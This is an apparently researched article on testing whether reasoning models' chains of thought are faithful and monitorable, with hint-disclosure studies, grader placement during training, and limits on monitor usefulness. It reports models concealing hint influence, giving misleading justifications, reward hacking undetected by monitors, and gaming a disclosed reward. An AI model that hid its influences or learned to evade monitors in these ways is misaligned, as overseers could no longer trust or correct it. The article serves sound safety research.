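| Filler in place of reasoning preserves accuracy | The model can do the task without readable steps | Whether its normal answers follow the text |
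| A probe finds the answer early | The information is present in the activations | Whether the model uses it |

These tests are more informative if the developer first has the model answer each question several times without reasoning and groups the questions by its accuracy. Truncating and corrupting the reasoning in each group then shows at what accuracy the answers start to depend on it. The developer should make these changes wherever the model reasons, and report results for the think block and the displayed answer separately. Running a few unmodified responses through the same software will show whether the answer extractor itself changes any answers.

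The developer should repeat the grouping after training, because the trained model may directly answer questions that the base model could solve only with written steps. This seems to have happened with the 7B image-quality model. A trained model's written reasoning can look as careful as before, or more so, even when the answer no longer depends on it.

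## Testing whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer

A model's answer can depend on its written steps even when those steps omit something that influenced it. Suppose a user adds "I think it's 418" to the question 17 × 24, and the model writes 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 78, total 418. If a researcher changes the 78 to 68, the model answers 408, so the answer depends on the steps. But the steps don't mention that the model wrote 78 because of the user's suggestion. Truncating or corrupting the steps can't uncover this omission, so researchers introduce an influence themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

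### The hint test

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues compared prompts that were alike except for one biasing feature, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers in the worked examples. As the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the design, the feature affected the final answer but none of the chains of thought mentioned it. Later researchers turned this into a test with four steps:

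1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to another option.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those responses name the hint in their reasoning as a reason for the answer.

The disclosure rate is the count from step 4 divided by the number of cases kept in step 3. The test needs the plain question because the reasoning alone can't show what the model would have answered without the hint.

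Some answers would have changed anyway. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. With the hint, 300 answers switch to the hinted option and 60 switch to one of the two remaining options. If chance switches are spread evenly, each of those two options received 30, so we can expect about 30 chance switches to the hinted option as well. If 108 of the 300 responses name the hint, then

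raw rate = 108 / 300 = 36%

corrected rate = 108 / (300 − 60/2) = 40%

The correction assumes that the reasoning mentioned the hint in none of the 30 chance switches. If it mentioned the hint in half of them, only 93 of the 108 mentions belong to answers that the hint changed, and the rate is 93/270, or 34%. A developer can check the estimate of chance switches by repeating the question with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint and counting how often the answer still moves to the hinted option.

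### Anthropic's 2025 study

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used exam and graduate-level science questions with six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion and an answer key the model wasn't supposed to have. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

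Further outcome-based reinforcement learning raised disclosure modestly before it levelled off. When training taught the models to exploit hints for reward, a form of reward hacking, they used the hints more and more but disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

Outcome rewards don't depend on whether a response mentions the hint. If training makes a model mention hints more often, the increase must come from some behavior that accompanies success, such as discussing the whole prompt before answering.

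### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's judgments of whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

| Hint | What the prompt contained | Answers that switched | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical information | The answer, said to come from unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |
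| Grader | The letter that the automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Metadata | Tags with an answer key inside | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Consistency | A claim that the model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the first position. Only 186 of 5,976 answers (about 3%) switched to it, and chance could explain many of those. The prompt also contained no added text for the model to mention, so Young left this hint out of the disclosure rates. He did not correct for chance on the other hints. This matters most for the consistency hint, where relatively few answers switched.

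The overall disclosure rate was 69.7%, well above the figures from Anthropic's study. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. Young concludes that training method and model family matter more than size. But the 12 models differ in many ways, so it isn't possible to tell from these data which part of their training made the difference.

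A model's average disclosure rate can hide large differences between types of hint. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed 96.4% of the grader hints that changed its answer but only 24.2% of the professor's opinions that did. Someone who tested it with grader hints alone would badly overestimate how often it discloses deference to an authority.

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of hints in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge may have used a broader standard. A disclosure rate therefore should not be treated as a fixed property of a model.

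Whether a hint is helpful or misleading may also affect how often a model mentions it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time on logic puzzles but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A misleading hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives the model a discrepancy to discuss that a helpful hint may not. Since all of Young's hints were misleading, his rates may overstate how often models acknowledge shortcuts that lead to the right answer, which are the ones an accuracy reward reinforces.

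### What a reader loses without the think block

Many applications show users only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured what those users miss by searching the think block and the answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". He used 10,506 responses that gave the hinted wrong answer. Here he didn't require that answer to differ from the one the model gave without the hint, but the total is almost the same as in his main study, so the two sets of cases must largely overlap.

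| Where the response mentions the hint | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Think block and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Think block only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The think block contains a mention of what influenced the answer in 87.8% of these responses, and the answer itself contains one in 32.8%. Hiding the think block leaves no visible mention in 63% of the responses that have one. Checking the answer as well as the think block finds only 48 more responses with a mention.

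How often a model mentions the hint only in its think block varies widely. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 19.6% of responses, DeepSeek-R1 in 23.7%, and StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash in 94.7%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its think blocks and in none of its 819 answers.

The answer format can explain most of these omissions. The prompt told the model to select one option, and the models with the largest gaps usually wrote a single letter after the think block. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned that A was correct, noticed that the answer key gave C, decided to follow the key and answered "C". The user still loses the information, but a one-letter answer leaves out every reason, so the gap can't show that the model was concealing the hint in particular. A developer could test for concealment by asking for a short justification in the answer and measuring the gap again.

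Young also read more than 60 responses, some of which gave users a misleading account. In one, R1's think block supported option B on a question about diabetic patients, but its answer defended the hinted option D with a claim about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the think block. This is worse than giving only the letter, because the claim gives the user a plausible but misleading reason for the answer. GPT-OSS-120B once wrote that it would leave a statement out of its final reasoning "to avoid confusion", which suggests a deliberate omission but not necessarily an intent to deceive.

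The keyword search probably exaggerates the gap. Its keywords include "consistent" for the consistency hint and "evaluation" for the grader hint, and both words can easily appear for unrelated reasons in a think block of several thousand tokens. For consistency hints, the search found a mention in about 83% of responses, whereas narrower patterns found one in 67.9% of nearly the same cases. About 6.5% of responses also reached a token limit, which could cut off an answer before it mentioned the hint. Neither problem is large enough to account for a gap of 55 points.

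Young suggests that outcome rewards may produce this split, because a model can use the think block to reach an answer by any means and then present it cleanly. He can't test this hypothesis with his data, which don't include the same model before and after training.

### Mentioning a hint or relying on it

The professor's opinion had one of the lowest disclosure rates when Claude judged the reasoning. But in the keyword search, only 2.4% of the responses that followed the professor mentioned neither him nor his authority. These results need not conflict, because the two methods may measure different things.

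Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases. Fixed text patterns counted 74.4% as disclosures. A pipeline that applied the patterns first, then passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models, counted 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 counted 69.7%. The pipeline's figure couldn't be lower than the patterns' because the panel could only add disclosures. The pipeline received at most 4,000 characters of each think block, roughly 1,000 tokens, so it could miss mentions elsewhere in the block.

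The next table shows where the pipeline and Claude disagreed.

| Hint | Both count a disclosure | Pipeline only | Claude only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 |
| Consistency | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 |
| Metadata | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 |
| Grader | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 |
| Unethical information | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 |

In a typical disputed case, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyzes the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The pipeline counts the mention, but Claude looks for evidence that the hint was a reason for the answer and takes the analysis as a sign that the model worked independently.

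A bare mention of the hint is enough for someone monitoring a model, who mainly needs to know that a professor's opinion could have influenced the answer. Judging whether the reasoning is faithful requires the stricter standard, because a model can mention the hint and still claim to have reached the hinted option independently. Unless the model switched answers by chance, that claim is probably false, since the model gave a different answer without the hint and the hinted option is wrong.

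The choice of classifier also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the pipeline and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third. Young had no human labels to show which verdicts were right, and he recommends reporting the range of results from at least two classifiers.

A language-model judge can usually agree with human labels and still be poor at detecting mentions of a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a judge that agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. This can happen when mentions are rare. For example, if 16 of 100 responses mention the hint and the judge flags 14, of which 5 are right, it makes 9 false flags and misses 11 mentions, but still agrees with people on the other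 80 responses. A developer should therefore check precision and recall on a labeled sample, not just agreement.

### Hints that need no reasoning

When a hint gives away the answer's letter, the model can copy it in a single forward pass, so the argument that long calculations have to pass through the text doesn't apply. A model's failure to mention such a hint may therefore be little evidence of whether it would mention a more complicated influence, such as a plan that it has to work out over many steps.

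Some evidence supports this objection. Weninger describes a study by Emmons and colleagues in which models were more likely to mention incorrect leaked hints on complex problems than on simpler ones. Wang argues that reasoning is mainly internal but accepts that chains of thought are easier to monitor when harmful behavior requires step-by-step computation.

However, models often do mention simple hints in their reasoning. In Young's main study, Claude classified the reasoning as relying on the leaked answer key in 79.4% of the cases where the key changed the answer, even though the models could have copied the letter without comment. A hint's simplicity therefore makes it possible for a model to use the hint without mentioning it, but not likely. Simplicity alone also can't explain why the same model mentions one simple hint and not another.

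A more demanding test would use a hint that reveals the answer only after a long calculation. The developer would first confirm that the model can't do the calculation without writing it down, and then plant the hint in an unrelated question. If the model uses the hint, some trace of the calculation should appear in its output. A model that uses the hint without leaving a visible trace may have found a shorter method or written the calculation in a form the reader doesn't recognize.

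### Can reasoning be faithful without naming the hint?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argued against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of a model's behavior. It estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Zaman and Srivastava replied that the hint test doesn't distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A short text can't describe everything that happens inside a network, so it may accurately describe part of the process and still leave out the hint.

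They tested three small instruction-tuned models and found that at least 80% of the responses that switched to the hinted answer did not name the hint. When they replaced the reasoning in those responses with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In another test of the same responses, they trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases where the test could be applied.

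These results show that the answer often depended on reasoning that did not name the hint, but not that a reader could have discovered the hint. In the example with 418, the answer depends on the written 78, but the reasoning does not mention the user's suggestion.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses that followed the hint would name it. With the professor's opinion, this reached almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. They take the increase as a sign that single responses are often incomplete. But if each response names the hint with a probability of 13%, then

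1 − (1 − 0.13)^16 = 0.89

A model can therefore score high over 16 attempts even if 87% of its individual responses leave out the hint, and a user normally sees only one response. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, drawing more samples barely raised the small models' scores. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this difference between hints is evidence against random disclosure, but scores would also barely rise if disclosure were random and had a very low probability in each response.

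Their most informative experiment separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let x be the plain question and x_h the question with the hint, and let c and c_h be the reasoning the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the hint is added but the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the question stays plain but the reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote under the hint. If the probability starts at 0.10 and rises to 0.30 with the hint alone and to 0.45 with the swapped reasoning alone, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35.

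With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not name the hint. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer, rather than only justifying one the model had already settled on. With metadata, the direct effect was usually larger, as we'd expect when the prompt contains the answer. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely, so the indirect effect isn't positive for every model and hint.

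Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that the reasoning is fake, but their evidence is less reassuring for detecting hidden influences. When a hint affects the answer through reasoning that doesn't mention it, that reasoning can be more misleading than text with no effect on the answer, because it persuades the reader with reasons unrelated to the hint. Training the answer to depend on the reasoning could strengthen this indirect effect without making the reasoning mention the hint.

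### Incomplete reasoning can still be informative

In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued that a chain of thought may be highly informative even if it is "unfaithful". A monitor only needs some text that is more likely to appear when the model does what the monitor is meant to detect. Young considers his comparison of think blocks and answers evidence for this view.

In the 883 disputed responses about the professor, the reasoning was informative about the influence even though its explanation of the answer was probably wrong. Claude judged that these responses did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, but they contained enough for the pipeline to detect it. A monitor that flagged every mention of the professor would have caught them, and someone could then have asked the question again without mentioning the professor.

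The argument is weaker when the text contains no trace of the influence. If a model mentions its reward hacks less than 2% of the time, reading its reasoning does little to help a monitor catch them, unless the monitor can recognize a hack from other signs, such as a justification that doesn't support the answer. The hint test also makes monitoring look easier than it is in practice, because the researcher knows which influence to look for.

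### What low and high rates permit

A disclosure rate helps a reader decide how much to infer when the reasoning doesn't mention a hint. The table assumes that a known kind of hint changes the answer in 30% of responses, and shows the probability that it changed a particular answer, given the reasoning. The third column matters because the reasoning may also mention a hint that didn't change the answer.

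| Case | Mentions when the hint changed the answer | Mentions when it didn't | Probability after a mention | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low disclosure | 40% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| High disclosure | 90% | 0% | 100% | 4% |
| High disclosure, frequent mentions | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |

When the rate is low, a think block that doesn't mention the hint only lowers the probability that the hint affected the answer from 30% to 20%, so it is weak evidence that the hint had no effect. The developer can conclude that the reasoning often leaves out this influence, but not that the answer was independent of the written steps, that the model concealed the hint on purpose, or that the reasoning would just as often leave out behavior that takes many steps to plan.

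If the disclosure rate is high, an influence the reasoning doesn't mention is more likely to have had no effect, but only if it resembles the influences tested. A high rate doesn't establish that the rest of the reasoning is accurate, or that the model would disclose a helpful shortcut as readily as a misleading hint. And if the model mentions nearly every hint it sees, whether or not it follows it, a mention is weak evidence that the hint decided the answer. The usual disclosure rate can't reveal this problem because it counts only responses in which the hint had an effect.

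To measure how training changed disclosure, a developer should test the model with the same hints before and after training, and also report how often it mentions the hint in responses that didn't follow it. The hints will probably work on different questions after training, so the developer should report separate results for the questions where the hint changed the answer both times. Otherwise disclosure could appear to rise only because the trained model no longer follows hints that it used to follow without mentioning them.

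## Keeping the tagged reasoning readable and informative

Most software splits a response at the closing think tag and sends the two parts to different destinations. An accuracy checker needs only the answer, while a monitor looking for misbehavior also needs the reasoning. The split matters most during training, because any text that reaches a grader can affect the reward, and the model then learns to write text that the grader scores highly.

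### Who reads each side of the closing tag

The reasoning can affect the score when a language model grades the whole response, but not when a fixed rule reads only the box after the tag. Confident reasoning may lead a model grader to accept a wrong answer, and training then makes such reasoning more common, even though the developer meant to reward correctness.

Separating the reasoning from the answer at the closing tag fails on some responses. If a response reaches the token limit inside the think block, it has no closing tag, and software that falls back on the full text passes the reasoning to every grader. A response can also contain several closing tags. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a January 2026 report on training small distilled R1 models under unusual settings, includes an example with eight. Splitting that response at the first tag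 would send graders and users pages of repeated working, while splitting it at the last would send them only junk. It is safer to give such a response no reward and not pass it to the other graders.

| Reader | Text it should get | Risk if the split is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy checker | After the tag | It accepts a guess from the working |
| Graders of style, safety or helpfulness | After the tag | Training shapes the reasoning to please them |
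| Users | The answer, plus any reasoning the developer chooses to show | They take discarded ideas for the answer |
| Monitor | Both parts, with no effect on the reward | It misses a plan in the block, or reasoning written after an empty one |

### Raw text, summaries and hidden reasoning

DeepSeek released R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, read its full reasoning and examine its activations. A hosted service can show the same text without giving access to activations or token probabilities. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) had to leave GLM-5.2 out of one analysis because its interface did not return probabilities for the reasoning tokens.

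Other developers show a summary that a language model writes from the raw reasoning, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Information can then be left out of the reasoning itself or lost in the summary. If the reasoning mentions an influence in 80% of the responses it affected, and the summarizer keeps half of those mentions, users see it in 40%. For the rest, they can't tell whether the reasoning or the summary left it out. A summarizer can also turn garbled text into clean prose, so a readable summary is no evidence that the raw reasoning is legible.

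When a developer hides the reasoning completely, outsiders can test only the answers. In Young's study of twelve open-weight models, more than half of the responses mentioned the planted hint only in the think block, so someone who saw only the answers would have missed those mentions.

Published tests can partly make up for the lack of access to hidden reasoning. OpenAI has released datasets and code for measuring monitorability, and has added results for older models, including o3 and GPT-5, to their system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release). Some of its tests rely on private or restricted data. Outside researchers can run the public tests on models whose reasoning they can read, but they have to rely on the developer's scores when the reasoning is hidden.

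| What the developer provides | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The full text, its probabilities, the activations and the effect of changing a step | How training rewarded the reasoning |
| Raw text from a service | Legibility and mentions of planted hints | That the service runs the model correctly |
| Summary | Whether the summary fits the answer | Whether the raw text is legible and what the summary omits |
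| Answer only | The answer and any reasoning after the block | Everything about the think block |

### Mixed languages

Nothing in R1-Zero's reward discouraged it from mixing English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, language consistency in a distilled 7B model declined during training without the language consistency reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, accuracy on mathematics was about the same and accuracy on programming dropped slightly. DeepSeek accepted this drop because people find the result easier to read.

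The reward depends on the words' language, not their meaning, so it has little direct effect on the reasoning's content. But a model can raise its score by adding filler. Reasoning with 80 English words out of 100 scores 0.8, and another 100 English words of filler would raise that to 0.9 without replacing any of the 20 non-English words.

Reasoning that mixes languages is a bigger problem for a person who knows only one of them than for a language-model monitor. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) encouraged a model to reason in various languages, and their monitor understood them well.

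### Illegible reasoning or a faulty server?

Some reasoning is unreadable in any language. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, gave 14 models graduate-level science questions and had GPT-4o score the legibility of their reasoning in chunks of about 5,000 characters. Text that scores 1 is clear, and text that scores above 5 is hard to monitor.

Every reasoning model in the study except the six Claude models sometimes produced illegible text, usually late in the think block, and then gave a coherent answer. In one R1 response about a chemical reaction, fluent reasoning broke down into strings such as "sending guilty ethan Benzyne A bridges C1 and C6". DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, almost never did this, so Jose suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause. Illegible text was also more common on harder questions.

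To test whether QwQ used the illegible text, Jose cut its reasoning where it became illegible and forced an answer, which he reports reduced accuracy by 53%. Commenters pointed out that the cut also removed everything that came later, including sensible steps between the strange words. Jose got similar results with chunks of 500 characters, but that test had the same flaw. In 100 responses to each question, legibility had almost no correlation with correctness (0.061 on average), so the illegible text does not seem to be a better way of reasoning.

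A more serious objection concerns R1's hosting. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment with the same code but a different hosting company.

| R1 on the same questions | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

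Both hosts seem to have used the same reduced numerical precision, so precision alone can't explain the difference. The lower accuracy suggests that the original host ran R1 incorrectly. On the questions where the original host's reasoning was most garbled, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the second host's. Choosing questions by the original host's worst output probably exaggerates this gap, but it doesn't affect the totals in the table.

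Jose found the new results convincing and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He thought the QwQ results were less sensitive to the host but wasn't confident. Another researcher had trouble reproducing R1's illegibility and found that different judges gave inconsistent scores, possibly because they penalized Chinese text that made sense in context.

R1's gibberish is therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does. A developer who sees such text should first run the same weights on another server with the same questions and compare both accuracy and legibility.

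### Temperature, drift and length budgets

Training settings can also produce strange text. The January 2026 report describes tests of three of these settings on distilled R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

The first was temperature, which controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. If one token is 900 times as probable as another at temperature 1, it is only about 93 times as probable at 1.5. Odd tokens then appear more often in correct responses, and GRPO reinforces them along with the rest of the response.

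On grade-school problems, the reasoning in some runs at temperature 1.5 with a bonus for varied output became full of nonsense, while accuracy stayed level or rose. Little or no nonsense appeared at 1.3 or without the bonus. On a harder problem set, nonsense appeared even without the bonus and remained when the researchers tested the model at temperature 1. The same strange tokens appeared in separate runs.

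The steps that solved the problem were still readable, so the models seem to have learned to ignore the nonsense between them. High temperature also garbled the final answers, so the experiment is less useful for explaining models whose answers stay readable.

The second setting was the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model. The researchers also reversed it so that it rewarded drift. Models often still solved the problem in clear language, then added long strings of random or repeated characters. Adding these characters after a finished solution is an easy way to drift without losing the accuracy reward. The response with eight closing tags came from one of these runs.

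For the third, the researchers gave the model a token budget and reduced its reward the further the response's length was from that budget. They hoped to produce compressed reasoning that was useful but hard to read, and largely failed. With a budget of 50 tokens on every problem, long training taught the model to write almost exactly 50 tokens and mostly stop calculating. In one problem, a runner finishes 200 meters in 18 seconds and wins by 7 seconds. The model wrote twice in its think block that "the result is 14 meters", with no calculation, when the right answer is 56.

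When the budget shrank gradually, responses fell to about 180 tokens and accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%. The model tended to plan the calculation in the think block and carry it out after the closing tag. A length penalty can therefore produce a short, readable block because the model does the work elsewhere or skips it.

### Ring-Zero and the model that judged it

Tang and colleagues tried to measure how easily people could follow the reasoning of Ring-Zero, their trillion-parameter model. They had a language model compare Ring-Zero's reasoning on 90 AIME problems with that of GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B. In each pair, the judge chose the reasoning with better logic, clearer wording and fewer flaws. It preferred Ring-Zero's reasoning to each of the others' by a wide margin.

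Tang and colleagues conclude that human readers find the reasoning easier to understand, but they used a model as the judge. Ring-Zero often divides its work into numbered steps, and on problems that all five models solved it used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as any of the others. The judge may have favored short text with headings, whether or not it was clearer. Removing the headings before the comparison would test this, and so would asking people to find the first mistake in a faulty solution.

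They also fine-tuned two smaller models on Ring-Zero's reasoning to see how well other models could learn from it. With 100,000 examples, a 32B Qwen model scored 78.4, compared with 72.6 for DeepSeek's version, trained on 800,000 examples from R1. A 70B Llama model scored 74.5 against 70.0. But Ring-Zero is also more accurate than R1, and solutions from a more accurate model can be better training data even if they are no easier for people to read.

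The numbered steps appeared without a reward for them, whereas the 104-billion-parameter model needed a reward to produce them. If this holds for other large models, developers may be able to get readable reasoning without grading how it looks.

### Rewarding how the reasoning looks

Ring-Zero's reasoning is sometimes informal. On one badly worded problem, it guessed which answer the question intended and wrote, "I'll wing it and go with 2". A style grader would probably penalize this sentence, even though it is the most useful one in the block because it shows that the answer is a guess. The model could avoid the penalty either by not guessing or by not saying that it guessed, and the grader could not tell which it had done.

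The same problem arises when a grader checks the reasoning for signs of cheating. Suppose a model can pass a programming task's tests by cheating. It earns one point for passing and, in some runs, a second point if the grader finds nothing suspicious.

| Response | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage with tests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats, and the reasoning reveals it | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Cheats, and the reasoning looks normal | 2 | +1.41 | +1 |
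| Honest attempt that fails, normal reasoning | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Honest attempt that fails, suspicious-looking reasoning | 0 | −1.41 | −1 |

If only passing the tests is rewarded, training favors cheating whether or not the reasoning reveals it. Adding the second reward makes training favor only the cheating that the grader misses. Cheating may then spread more slowly at first, but better tests would remove the incentive to cheat at all.

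Anwar and colleagues trained models with a reward of this kind on three tasks, and the monitor was less accurate on all three than it was without the reward. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Choosing what graders read is one of the decisions that affect it most directly.

### Grading only the answer

If graders don't see the think block, training no longer directly rewards reasoning for looking good, but grading the answer still changes the reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways this "feedback spillover" happens.

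Penalizing what a model writes in its answer can also change what it writes in its think block, because the two are correlated. Suppose a tutoring company penalizes answers that mention a leaked answer key. Responses that mention the key in the answer usually mention it in the think block too. Since the penalty applies to the whole response, it makes both mentions less likely.

A developer could apply the penalty only to tokens after the closing tag. The second kind of spillover would remain, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. An update that makes the model less likely to mention the key in its answers can have the same effect on its reasoning.

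In either case, the model may stop mentioning the key but keep using it. The *Roadmap* notes that penalizing mentions of cheating in the output can also suppress them in the reasoning, while the cheating continues. It also says it is unclear whether this pressure could lead models to reason in a hidden code.

The separation can also fail by accident. OpenAI found that graders had read the reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined the company's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with its analysis. That is reassuring about those runs, but developers can't assume the same result with a stronger grader or longer exposure.

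### How much a monitor can learn

Anwar and colleagues put a limit on how much the reasoning can help a monitor. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The uplift δ is the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of one that reads only the prompt. They show that

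0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

where I measures the information that the reasoning adds about the property once we know the prompt. If it adds 0.02 units (nats), the uplift is at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If it adds nothing, reading it can't help.

Reasoning can be closely tied to the output and still fail to help, because

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The last term is information about everything else in the output. A think block containing a plan for a program's variable names and layout shares a lot of information with the program, but may reveal nothing about cheating.

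Accuracy is also a crude measure when misbehavior is rare. If reading the reasoning raises the estimated probability of cheating from 5% to 40%, the best single guess is still "no cheating", so the reasoning doesn't improve accuracy. But it would help a developer decide which responses to inspect.

A real monitor does worse than an ideal one for two reasons. It may misunderstand what the reasoning implies about the output, or it may fail to recognize the property it is checking for even when it knows the output. Using a monitor that is better at judging cheating helps with the second problem but not the first.

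Anwar and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on three tasks whose scoring the models could exploit. The programming task scored only two visible tests and held back a third. The mathematics task accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. The last task was to translate theorems into Lean, a formal language, and the checker verified only that the result compiled.

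When training used only the task reward, monitor accuracy fell sharply on mathematics and Lean, although nothing penalized the reasoning. The models wrote what looked like a genuine attempt at the problem and then exploited the loophole. The system prompt for the mathematics task contained hints about the negative numbers, so the models could probably use them without reasoning and had little need to mention them.

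The researchers added a reward for reasoning that makes the output easier to predict. For response i in a group of K, it starts from

Î_i = log π(o_i | z_i, x) − log [(1/K) × Σ_k π(o_i | z_k, x)]

The score is the natural log of the ratio between an output's probability after its own reasoning and its average probability after all the reasoning texts in the group. Suppose a group has 16 texts, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15. The average is 0.097, so the score is about 2.1. If the probability is 0.8 after every text, the score is 0, because the particular reasoning made no difference.

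The next table gives legibility and coverage scores from 0 to 4, assigned by GPT-5.4-mini. Coverage is how completely the reasoning explains the output.

| Reward | Programming: coverage, legibility | Mathematics: coverage, legibility | Lean: coverage, legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81, 4.00 | 2.13, 3.97 | 0.98, 4.00 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67, 4.00 | 3.27, 3.95 | 0.97, 4.00 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60, 3.99 | 3.33, 3.95 | 2.47, 4.00 |

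Legibility was almost perfect in every run, including those where the monitor had become unreliable. Coverage can also mislead, because on programming and mathematics it rose when the researchers added the monitor reward, even though the monitor got worse. The information reward kept monitor accuracy high on those two tasks and reduced cheating on all three, with a weaker effect on Lean.

Response length was no better as an indicator. On the programming task, the longest responses came from the runs with only the task and monitor rewards, where the reasoning had become misleading. On a separate task with simple equations, pressure to mislead the monitor shortened a small model's responses to about 100 tokens instead of 150. Anwar and colleagues conclude that length is a poor proxy for how much thinking goes into an output.

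The information reward has its own risks, since it also trains the reasoning. It measures how much information the model itself gets from the text, so reasoning written in a private code could score well. In one run with a 3B model, the information score was the highest of any run, but the reasoning became unreadable to the monitor and task accuracy collapsed. Weighting the reward too heavily also reduced the number of correct programs.

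The researchers then tested whether a larger model would exploit the reward when told about it. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and told it that the evaluator favored predictable answers. The share of responses that stated the answer at least twice in the reasoning rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of them, and the information score changed little. The reward is therefore a promising experiment, but a developer who uses it needs a separate monitor to check the result.

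### Why disobedience can be reassuring

A model that can't change its reasoning on request may also be unable to change it to mislead a monitor. Researchers therefore test controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about what it writes in the think block.

*ReasonIF* (2025), a benchmark by Kwon and colleagues, tests whether models follow instructions in their reasoning, including instructions about language, format and length. The best of the open models tested followed fewer than 25% of the instructions, and the models did worse as tasks got harder. According to Van Deventer and colleagues' summary of CoT-Control, a 2026 benchmark by Yueh-Han and colleagues, models also mostly failed to follow such instructions in their reasoning but readily followed them in their answers, and larger models were more controllable. A developer therefore can't rely on a prompt to keep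 a model from mixing languages in its reasoning.

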